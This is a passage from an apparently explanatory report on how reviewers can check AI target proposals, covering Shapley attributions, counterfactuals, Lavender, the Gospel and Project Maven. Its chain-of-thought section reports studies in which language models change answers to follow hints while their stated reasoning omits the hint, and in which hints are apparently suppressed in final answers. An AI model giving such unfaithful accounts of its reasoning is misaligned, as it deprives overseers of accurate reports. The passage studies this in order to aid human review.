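Travel adds 0.12 to the score if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes last, because the model reacts to the combination. Shapley's formula averages over every possible order:

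φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The average score when the software keeps the features in S is v(S), which the table gives. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For travel, the sum is:

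(1/3 × 0.12) + (1/6 × 0.54) + (1/6 × 0.24) + (1/3 × 0.75) = 0.42

The same calculation gives 0.33 for the calls and 0.15 for the SIM changes. Together with the average of 0.01, the shares add up to 0.91.

The adviser now knows that travel did most to raise this phone's score above the average, which is a fact about the model. A lorry driver who lets other people ring him because he is short of credit, and who buys whichever SIM card is cheapest, could have the same three values as a courier. The model would give both men 0.91, and the formula would break that score down in the same way. Once the adviser has the three values, the breakdown therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and does not change the odds that the man is a courier or a fighter.

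The breakdown does help her decide what to ask next. She can check sources other than the man's phone records to find out whether he drives for a living. A breakdown can also expose bad data. If the house stands between two masts and the phone switches between them all night, the largest part of the score may be based on journeys that never happened.

The division also depends on which phones the engineers use for comparison. Suppose they used only lorry drivers who travel exactly as much as this man and otherwise vary as the general population does. Keeping his travel value would then change nothing, so travel's share would be zero. The average score would be 0.13, the calls would account for 0.555 and the SIM changes for 0.225. Travel would no longer be the main reason, even though the phone, the model and the score are unchanged. A reviewer who sees only a bar chart of the shares would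 need to ask which phones were used for comparison.

When a model has dozens of related features, filling in values at random produces phones that could not exist, such as one that crosses the country every week but has only ever used the masts in one village. The model's scores for these phones mean little. Other attribution methods handle this differently. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, note that explanation methods often give conflicting accounts of the same model and case.

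### Heat maps and counterfactuals

For an image, the features are pixels, and the software usually shows their contributions as a coloured overlay called a heat map. One way to make a heat map is to cover part of the image with a grey square, run the detector again and record how far the score for "truck" falls, then repeat this across the whole image. Other methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

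The map shows roughly which part of the picture the score came from. If the bright area covers the road and not the vehicle, the detector may have learned to associate trucks with roads, and the reviewer has good reason to distrust the label. A bright area over the vehicle does little to confirm the label, because the network might be responding to the outline, the colour or a tarpaulin, and the maps for "truck" and "missile launcher" could cover the same patch. Some methods also tend to trace the edges of objects, which looks convincing even if the network didn't use those edges. Developers can check for this by scrambling the network's weights. If the map hardly changes, it wasn't showing what the network had learned. Even a sound map doesn't show who is in the truck.

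A counterfactual describes what would have to be different for this person not to be marked. If the threshold is 0.60, the counterfactual for the invented phone might be that it would have scored 0.58 if its owner had kept one SIM card all month. The adviser might not have guessed this from the Shapley shares, where the SIM changes had the smallest share, 0.15. She learns that the case depends on a habit with many innocent explanations. But a normal amount of travel or a few outgoing calls would also have brought the score below the threshold, so the software or its designer has to choose which counterfactual to display.

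A counterfactual can show that a person would not have been marked if some detail had been different, but not that the person would have been innocent. A courier who kept one SIM card would have escaped the system and still been a courier. For the same reason, a counterfactual also shows how to evade the system, which gives an agency a motive to restrict who sees it.

Research on whether counterfactuals help people is divided. Ziadeh and Knoche compared 37 user studies of AI assistance and report that in some, counterfactuals raised trust and made people spend longer considering a recommendation. Other researchers found no such benefit and suggested that counterfactuals only added to the mental workload. It would be good for people to spend longer considering a target proposal, but greater trust would be welcome only if the proposal were right.

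### What a language model writes about its reasoning

A language model can explain its answers in fluent prose, which a random forest or image detector can't do on its own. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. They commonly test this by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the answer changes to match, and then checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

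Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases with a written hint, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose experiment was Young's starting point, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that this is partly because the new hints were more explicit.

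The kind of hint made a large difference. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent of those presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, and only 35.5 per cent of those stating that the model had chosen that answer before. A target folder may well contain material like the last two, such as a senior officer's view of the man or an earlier assessment. If a model's summary follows either one, its stated reasons may mention only the phone calls and meetings.

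These percentages are less certain than they look. Young used another language model to judge whether each passage acknowledged the hint, and had no hand-labelled cases to check its judgements against. A second automatic method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, and a rate for the professor's opinion of 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, leaving nothing to acknowledge.

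A reviewer may see the final answer without the working. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the working in about 87.5 per cent of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the models were told to select one option, so some of the gap may exist because their answers were too short to mention the hint. Either way, a reviewer who can obtain the working should ask for it.

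Some evidence also favours stated reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer, as it probably would for a long calculation. The paper also cites a finding that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model may not need many written steps to judge from a page of reports whether a man is a courier. A reviewer also can't assume that a larger model's reasoning is more faithful, because the findings conflict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that earlier tests found less faithful reasoning in larger models, *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that similar tests found the reverse, and Young found almost no relation with size.

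A reviewer who can rerun the model can learn more by testing its stated reasons than by reading them. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a test in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a summary describes a man as a probable courier because of a night meeting. The reviewer removes the report of the meeting and requests a new summary. If the new summary still describes him as a probable courier, the meeting was not decisive. If it doesn't, the model did depend on that report, and she can find out whether the meeting took place and what it was for.

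### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An accurate explanation could still fail to help anyone reject a bad proposal. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each person looked at 16 car listings, with photographs and specifications, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave them advice, which the researchers arranged to be right on exactly 75 per cent of the listings. Half the participants also read the model's reasons.

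When people saw the reasons, they followed correct advice in 74.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.9 per cent without them. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They did so in 37.7 per cent of cases with reasons and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. Their share of correct decisions rose from about 62 to about 65 per cent. This gain was real, but it came from agreeing with the model more often, and someone who agreed every time would have been correct in 75 per cent of cases.

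The value of such a gain depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose only 10 of every 100 proposals are correct, as in one of the SKYNET calculations, and reviewers behave as these car buyers did. With explanations, they would approve 7.5 of the 10 correct proposals instead of 7, and 56 of the 90 wrong ones instead of 54. These figures are not predictions, since reviewers who knew that most proposals were wrong would presumably be more sceptical. But they show why a rise in average accuracy in the car experiment is poor evidence that explanations would be a safeguard in targeting.

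Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, beside the combined advice. These participants rejected wrong advice less often, in 35.8 per cent of cases instead of 41.9 per cent. Seeing the separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the advice when the two agreed and had no effect when they conflicted. Yet the researchers had chosen the listings so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts matched, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. In real intelligence work, agreement between two sources is evidence if they are independent. But a display that shows "phone data" and "video" both pointing to the same man would encourage the same compliance when both depend on one mistaken identification.

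Car buyers with no lives at stake differ greatly from military lawyers, but the result fits most of the earlier experiments that Mishra and colleagues review, in which explanations made people follow advice more without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They cite one exception, where people relied less on wrong answers after noticing inconsistencies within the explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that researchers too often test explanations on people who are not the intended users. They report that subject experts want to know how the model works overall and rely less on explanations of single results, because they can decide from the raw data.

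*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes helping people understand a system from getting them to consider the evidence themselves. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on advice depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they have an explanation. The official with the video of the unarmed person could make such a check, but the adviser with a phone score cannot unless somebody gives her evidence from outside the phone records.

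### Simple models, added explanations or trained handlers

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain complex models and instead use models they can inspect directly. An explanation, in her view, is usually a second, simpler model of the first. Unless it matches the original everywhere, which would make the original unnecessary, it is wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. This objection is weaker against an exact Shapley calculation, which describes the model correctly and misleads only when somebody takes it as a description of the man being assessed.

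Rudin also argues that inspectable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data come as meaningful features. SKYNET used such features, but the NSA's results do not settle whether she is right. The centroid, which is simple enough to inspect, did far worse than the forest. A single small tree or a short list of rules would have been a fairer test, but the analysts gave no results for either. Her proposal is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

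People who favour added explanations accept the complex model for its accuracy and hope that users will learn when to rely on it. The car experiment partly supports them, since people made more correct decisions overall. Their disagreement with Rudin depends partly on the reviewer's purpose. Explanations may help if her job is to raise the average quality of decisions, but the evidence is discouraging if her job is to stop the wrong ones.

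Two papers of July 2026 defend a third position, that people can responsibly use some opaque systems if they test them and know them well. Nathan Wood wrote one and co-wrote the other with Andrew Rebera, so the papers are not independent. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares the person in charge of an opaque system to a military dog handler. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for what it does once off the leash. Wood wants the future handlers of an AI system to take part in its training, try to trick or break it, and review its failures with the technicians after each deployment. They would also have to halt any strike they judged too dangerous to civilians.

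Wood accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system, but he warns that they could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's intuitions. He concedes that the comparison with dogs has limits, because a fault in networked software, unlike a dog's mistake, can spread to many weapons at once.

A more serious difficulty with target proposals is that people can learn from experience only if they find out when they were wrong. A dog handler sees whom the dog has bitten, but a reviewer may never learn whether the dead man was a courier, because the assessment after a strike need not cover that. Testing is difficult for the same reason, since engineers can test a truck detector on thousands of pictures of known vehicles, but the NSA had only seven courier phones. Wood and Rebera themselves observe that developers may replace a system within weeks, before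 anyone has fully reviewed it, which leaves little time to get to know it.

Their own paper starts from the rule that a commander should not deploy an opaque system by default. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload. A commander should delegate to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the critical decisions, and if simpler systems or human subordinates cannot take on the work. If she delegates in this way and still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, she has delegated too much.

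This is stricter than "accept opacity" suggests, and it would rule out using such a system merely to produce more targets. But it brings in the opaque system when the commander is closest to exhaustion. That may be a sensible trade-off if the system intercepts incoming missiles. If it proposes people to strike, she would have to judge each proposal when she was least able to. Wood and Rebera offer trained judgement as a complement to explanations and institutional rules, and a commander reviewing target proposals would need at least the support of both.

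### When the source is secret

None of these approaches helps if the reviewer isn't allowed to see where the information came from. Even with the written rule about listed compounds and phone numbers, the adviser could confirm every visit and call but couldn't check whether an allied agency had good reason to list the number.

Global explanations face the same obstacle. Developers sometimes publish a model card, a short document describing a model's training data, known biases and intended use. Ziadeh and Knoche report that these cards made people less likely to follow wrong advice in some studies but had no effect in others. For a targeting model, the entry on training data would have to explain how the agency came to regard certain people as couriers, which could reveal an informant or an intercepted line.

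The adviser could still ask someone with the necessary clearance whether the listing rests on anything besides phone records. An agency could answer this narrower question without naming its source. If the listing rests only on phone records, the list and the score may be the same evidence counted twice.

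## Checking people and buildings marked by Lavender and the Gospel

The legal adviser in the farmhouse case could not judge the score because the evidence behind it was secret. Israeli analysts reviewing target proposals in Gaza may have been better able to judge them. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. The dispute over Gaza is about whether the army required analysts to look at this information, and how long they spent on it if they did.

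Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes places to bomb, mainly buildings. Most of what outsiders know about how the systems are used comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have confirmed that they use the Gospel, but they deny much of what the officers said about Lavender.

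### Proposals for buildings and scores for people

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Sources said the Gospel automatically recommended attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, lived. The IDF had already announced that the Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day.

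Dwoskin describes the Gospel as a system made up of hundreds of smaller algorithms. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, pools intercepted messages, satellite images, social media and other data, and the algorithms search this pool for signs of possible targets. Engineers trained one to search satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging when they buried a rocket. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Analysts vet the results, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the IDF's "target bank".

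*Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, doubted that even the IDF had a system as sophisticated and autonomous as the early reports suggested. Dwoskin's account, in which many narrow detectors pass their results to an analyst, is easier to believe because such a system could readily be built with ordinary machine learning.

Lavender feeds its estimates into the Gospel. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the second investigation by +972 and Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Three people told Dwoskin that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, or appearing in Hamas files could raise a person's score.

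A Hamas file at least names the person, whereas a WhatsApp group might belong to a family or a street. Changes of address are a particular problem in wartime. Within two months of the war's start, 1.7 million people in Gaza, the vast majority of the population, had left their homes, according to UN figures that +972 Magazine cites. If the engineers had estimated before the war how unusual frequent moves were, people who had only fled the bombing would now get higher scores. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone corrected for this.

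### Whom the training data counted as an operative

Lavender learned what to look for from people whom the IDF already regarded as operatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) links it to a method called positive-unlabelled learning, which engineers use when they have a list of known members of a group but no list of confirmed non-members. In a common version, the model first estimates how likely someone with certain habits is to be on the known list. Dividing by the share of all members who are on the list turns this into an estimate of membership:

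P(member) = P(on the known list) ÷ share of members who are on the list

If 12 per cent of the people with a certain pattern of calls and journeys are on the list, and the engineers believe that the list covers one member in five, they would estimate that 60 per cent of people with this pattern are members. If the list actually covers two members in five, the correct figure is 30 per cent. This calculation also assumes that listed members are typical of all members, though an intelligence agency's list probably includes too many who are easy to notice. An analyst reviewing one man's file could not test either assumption.

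After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington policy institute, described a related gap in the Gospel's data. The system had data on what was a target but none on what wasn't, because the army had discarded the intelligence that analysts ruled out. Those rejected cases would have been useful for training the software to recognize things that resemble targets but aren't.

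The list of known operatives may also have been too broad. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that they had put civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry on the list, though he did not consider them militants. A model trained on those labels will mark other rescue workers even when it works as designed.

Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked other people by mistake, including relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Identity records might distinguish two men with the same name. An analyst checking a second-hand phone would need recent evidence of who was using it. Every fact in the civil defence worker's file might be right, in which case an analyst who objected would have to dispute the army's definition of an operative.

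### Lowering the threshold

According to Abraham's sources, the number of people Lavender marked kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. One source said that on days when they were short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

A table with invented figures shows what this does to a list:

| Threshold | People marked | Marked people who are not members | Error rate for the whole list | Error rate among those just added |
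|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| 70 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 27% | 60% |
| 60 | 27,000 | 14,800 | 55% | 90% |

When the threshold falls from 80 to 70, a man with a score of 74 becomes a possible target, although nothing about him has changed and no analyst has considered him. Whoever lowered the threshold added 5,000 people to the list without reading their names. An analyst who opens his file can't tell that he is a marginal case unless her screen shows both his score and the current threshold. If she has heard that the list is 90 per cent accurate, she will be far too confident that he is a member, because most of the people added with him are not.

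The army could also lengthen the list by changing who counted as an operative. One of Abraham's sources recalled that when the army defined the term more broadly, the machine began to mark civil defence workers and police officers.

Before the war, Abraham reports, the IDF used the term "human target" only for senior operatives, whom it was permitted to kill at home even with civilians nearby. After 7 October 2023, it extended the term to all members of the armed wings, whatever their rank. It therefore needed tens of thousands of names, too many for the older method, in which an analyst built each case by hand.

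### What a sample check can establish

According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. If the whole list had the same 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of its 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

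This 90 per cent is a positive predictive value, so it needs no adjustment for the base rate. It is also far higher than any plausible figure for SKYNET, though Lavender was used to find a much larger group in a much smaller population.

Suppose the sample contained 300 people, of whom 30 were wrong. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

The true error rate would then probably be between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. That is reasonably precise for a decision about the whole list, and a sample of 3,000 would only narrow the margin to about 1.1 points.

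A larger sample would not help if the checkers' definition of a correct answer was wrong. Suppose that 40 of the 270 people they approved were police officers or rescue workers, accepted because Hamas ran the ministry that paid them. On a stricter definition, 70 of the 300 (23 per cent) would be wrong, equivalent to about 8,600 people on the full list. The checkers may also have relied on the same phone records and files that had produced the scores, in which case they would tend to repeat Lavender's mistakes and count them as correct.

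Another figure gives some reason to suspect a broad definition. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, +972 Magazine reported. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants, more than Hamas's estimated membership. The estimate was rough, and Islamic Jihad's members could account for some of the difference. But even if there were a few thousand more militants, Lavender would have had to find nearly all of them. It seems likelier that the estimate was too low or that the checkers counted people the estimate left out.

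The result also applied only to the threshold and definition in force when staff drew the sample. If the army later lowered the threshold, it needed a new sample, ideally drawn from the people it had just added. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

### Twenty seconds to confirm that the target was a man

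An average error rate of 10 per cent might be tolerable in a list of leads if reviewers then removed most of the errors. According to Abraham, the army did not require officers to check why Lavender had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One of his sources, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was male, and that he had "zero added value as a human". The longer quotation in ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (2024) includes a condition that shorter versions leave out, which is that permission to bomb was still subject to an examination of the expected harm to civilians. The 20 seconds therefore covered whether this was the right person, not the entire approval of the strike.

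The check made some sense, because the two armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman's voice meant that the person using the phone was not a militant. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from men who had given their phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of these. Suppose analysts hear a man's voice for 98 per cent of the real militants and 80 per cent of the people marked by mistake. The chance that a marked person is a militant would then rise from 90 per cent before the check to about 92 per cent for those who pass it.

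Checking all 37,000 people on the list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets early in the war. If 100 of them had been on duty at any time and had done nothing else, they could have spent half an hour on each person and finished in less than eight days. This is a best case, because they had other work, including the Gospel's proposals. It still suggests that the army could have done much longer reviews if it had accepted a slower start or a shorter list.

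B.'s own figures also support this. He said he did dozens of these checks a day, and 50 would have taken him 17 minutes, so he must have spent the rest of his shift on other tasks or other stages of the same strikes.

Dwoskin's sources said that vetting a proposal from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that an analyst originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one when the war began. Another said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

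The effect of each of those rules depends on how reliable the human sources are. Suppose each source wrongly confirms one innocent person in five, and the sources are independent. Of 3,700 people marked by mistake, requiring two sources would leave about 150 still marked, requiring one would leave 740, and requiring none would leave all 3,700.

Senior commanders were poorly placed to catch analysts' mistakes because the intelligence summaries they received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, Dwoskin reports. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, and he was unsure whether even the people who wrote the summaries knew the difference. This mattered because an internal audit had found that some of the systems for processing Arabic misinterpreted key slang. For instance, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean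 a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings.

### From a marked man to a house

Lavender marked people, but an air strike also requires a location. Abraham's sources described a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted operators when a marked man entered his family's home. They said the army preferred to attack marked men at home because they were easier to find there than during military activity.

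This added steps that the sample check had not tested. The phone had to be with its owner, the address had to be his, and he had to stay there until the bomb fell. Suppose 90 per cent of marked men are militants, the phone is with the right man 90 per cent of the time, and he is still at home 80 per cent of the time. If these are independent, the target is a militant and at home in only about 65 per cent of strikes.

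On 10 October 2023, the Israeli Air Force bombed an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood and killed 40 people, most of them women and children. +972 Magazine reports that Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. A reviewer who checked only whether a Hamas member lived there would have correctly confirmed it, even though the member was out. It is not known whether Lavender or the Gospel had any part in the strike.

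Some soldiers had better evidence of who was in a house. Dwoskin describes a method of obtaining real-time photographs of people at home. Facial recognition software then compared these with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches appeared accurate, but they showed only that the man in the house was the man in the database. Some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed he was still an active member of Hamas.

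The Gospel's proposals for buildings raise a different difficulty. During the first five days of the war, the IDF classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed as "power targets", a category that includes high-rise blocks and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the file usually contained some link to Hamas, such as a spokesman's office on one floor. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could do so. If he was right, a reviewer who finds such a link learns almost nothing about whether this building differs from the one next door. She would have to ask what the office was used for and whether that justified destroying the floors above and below. One source from the unit that produced targets said its staff had no time to examine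 any target in depth, and that the army judged them by how many they generated.

These accounts mostly concern crewed aircraft. One source described six planes bringing down an empty tower with several tons of bombs. In earlier wars, drones had watched to confirm that the residents had left. Abraham reports that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior suspects marked by Lavender, to save expensive ones. The IDF says that trained pilots drop such unguided bombs. Drones also supplied footage for estimating how many civilians remained in an area. In 2026, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz cited internal military documents in reporting that Hermes drones on surveillance and strike missions over Gaza carried other software, called Server in the Sky, which detects and classifies targets on board. None of these accounts links a particular drone strike to a Lavender score.

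### The army's denial and the evidence since

The IDF answered the Lavender report in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Four days after the report appeared, UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman had publicly defended Lavender as a way to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

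The army's denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with what three people told Dwoskin, that Lavender scores people by their likelihood of membership. Its statement about analysts is harder to test, because it describes what the directives required, while the officers described what they did. Both could be true if units ignored the directives during the first weeks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan side with the army. They consider the software's output only a "very preliminary" step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". If this happened for every person marked, a 10 per cent error rate in Lavender would be a poor guide to the error rate of the strikes.

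Later coverage made the officers' claims look better supported than they were. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 shared its interviews with the Guardian before publication. Many other outlets then repeated the claims, so the 37,000, the sample check and the 20 seconds all come from the same six people. Dwoskin's investigation is better corroboration because it draws on some documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, though most of them are again anonymous and a few could be the same officers. It supports the claims about the scoring and the occasional male-only check. RUSI cautions that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

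Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, which reports an experiment with US military cadets, that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They cite only Dwoskin's article, whose range of three minutes to five hours is good evidence that reviews of a few seconds were not the general rule. But the article also includes the source who said that confirming a male target was sometimes enough, and the soldier who saw attacks with no corroboration, so it does not refute B.'s account of his own work. Their point about commanders is sound. It also fits Abraham's account, in which the army knew about the 10 per cent and approved the list anyway.

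Newer evidence mostly concerns the computing behind such systems. An Associated Press investigation of company documents, carried by Fortune (2025), found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October 2023 attack. This figure indicates how much more data the army was processing, but not how carefully anyone read the results. The investigation also quoted an intelligence officer who had found a spreadsheet titled "finals" attached to several people's profiles. It listed about 1,000 students taking exams, whom the system had treated as potential militants. He said the army could have wrongly targeted them if he had not caught the mistake.

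## Checking machine detections in Project Maven

Lavender's scores estimated a man's allegiance, which no photograph could show. The first software from Project Maven, the US programme announced in 2017, labelled objects in drone video as vehicles or people. These labels are much easier to check, because a reviewer with the video can often see whether they are right. But the programme has since grown into a system that takes a detection through most of the steps towards a strike, and its reviewers also have to judge who is in the vehicle and what they are doing there.

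Much of the public record comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spoke to the programme's first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, every Friday for a year. Her book *Project Maven* came out in 2026.

### How the software learned to find a truck

Analysts could not keep up with the video from US drones. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Maven's engineers wanted a neural network to search the video first.

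To train it, people drew boxes around objects in still images and gave each box a label such as "vehicle". By December 2017 they had labelled about 150,000 images. Training then brings the network's boxes closer to the human ones, in position as well as label. Engineers usually measure position by overlap:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

Suppose a person draws a box 10 pixels wide and 10 high around a truck, and the network draws one of the same size 5 pixels to the right. The boxes share 50 of the 150 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.33. A common rule requires at least 0.5, so the test would record a missed truck and a false detection, although an analyst would say the software had found the truck. An accuracy figure therefore depends partly on how strictly the engineers score position.

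The network draws boxes on each frame of new footage and gives each box a label and a confidence value between 0 and 1. The software displays the boxes with values above a threshold. A confidence of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of such boxes are correct. Engineers have to measure how many are correct using footage whose contents they already know, and the result may not hold in another country or season.

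The table uses invented figures for a day's footage containing 200 vehicles:

| Threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False boxes | Share of boxes that are vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 | 80 | 30 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 240 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 190 | 10 | 3,000 | 6% |

An analyst can dismiss most false boxes by looking at them. A missed vehicle has no box, so she will discover it only if she watches the footage herself. Commanders who fear an ambush will want a low detection threshold, which gives their analysts thousands of boxes to dismiss. Missed objects can also endanger civilians. If staff rely on the boxes to judge who is near a target, and the software has missed a child beside a truck, the strike will look safer than it is.

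Maven's first detectors annoyed the analysts who used them. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that the programme took the detectors to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017, after training them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each frame separately, so the markings flickered as it found an object in some frames and lost it in others. It also picked up everything, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

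A common remedy for flicker is to display a box only if it appears in, say, five of the last ten frames. The resulting steady box is easier to watch than a flickering one but only slightly better evidence, because the detector tends to repeat its errors. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so a boulder that resembles a crouching man in one will resemble him in the next nine. The rule would remove far more false boxes if errors in different frames were independent. A detector that found a real truck in 60 per cent of frames and drew a false box at some particular spot in 1 per cent would then display the truck 83 per cent of the time and the false box about once in 40 million tries.

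The programme then sent Baledogle someone who knew the analysts' work and who persuaded them to try again and help adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark an object with a box or a blob. A blob could hide what a man had on his shoulder, and the analyst needed to see whether it was a weapon. Eventually the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed, which won over some sceptics. Even so, Manson called the technology "extremely shonky for years after that".

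### What the accuracy figures leave out

The best-known public accuracy figures are from February 2024, when Manson reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the programme's main tester, could correctly identify a tank about 84 per cent of the time. Maven's rate was about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

Even with these figures, the software could be useful because it can search video that analysts have no time to watch. If analysts have an 84 per cent success rate but can watch only one hour of video in 20, they will find about 4 per cent of all the tanks in the footage. Software that searches all the video would find 60 per cent. This advantage is hard to dismiss given the volume of imagery. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's pictures from its satellites,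 according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

However, a reviewer cannot work out how often a box is wrong from the 60 per cent figure alone. She also needs the number of false boxes and, as the drop in snow shows, results for conditions like those in the images she is checking. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US staff in Europe found that the detectors were not suited to the snow or the tanks. Bateman and Manson report that the staff gathered more satellite images, asked technology companies for better algorithms and had the models retrained overnight. Such retraining can improve a detector quickly, but earlier test results are then a poor guide to its performance.

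No comparable public figures have replaced those of 2024. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the error rate could be controlled fairly well, but she thought this claim needed continual testing. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, the data company that builds much of the system, declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran. The 60 per cent figure is therefore out of date, and outsiders do not know how much the rate has changed.

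### The vehicle at Barisha

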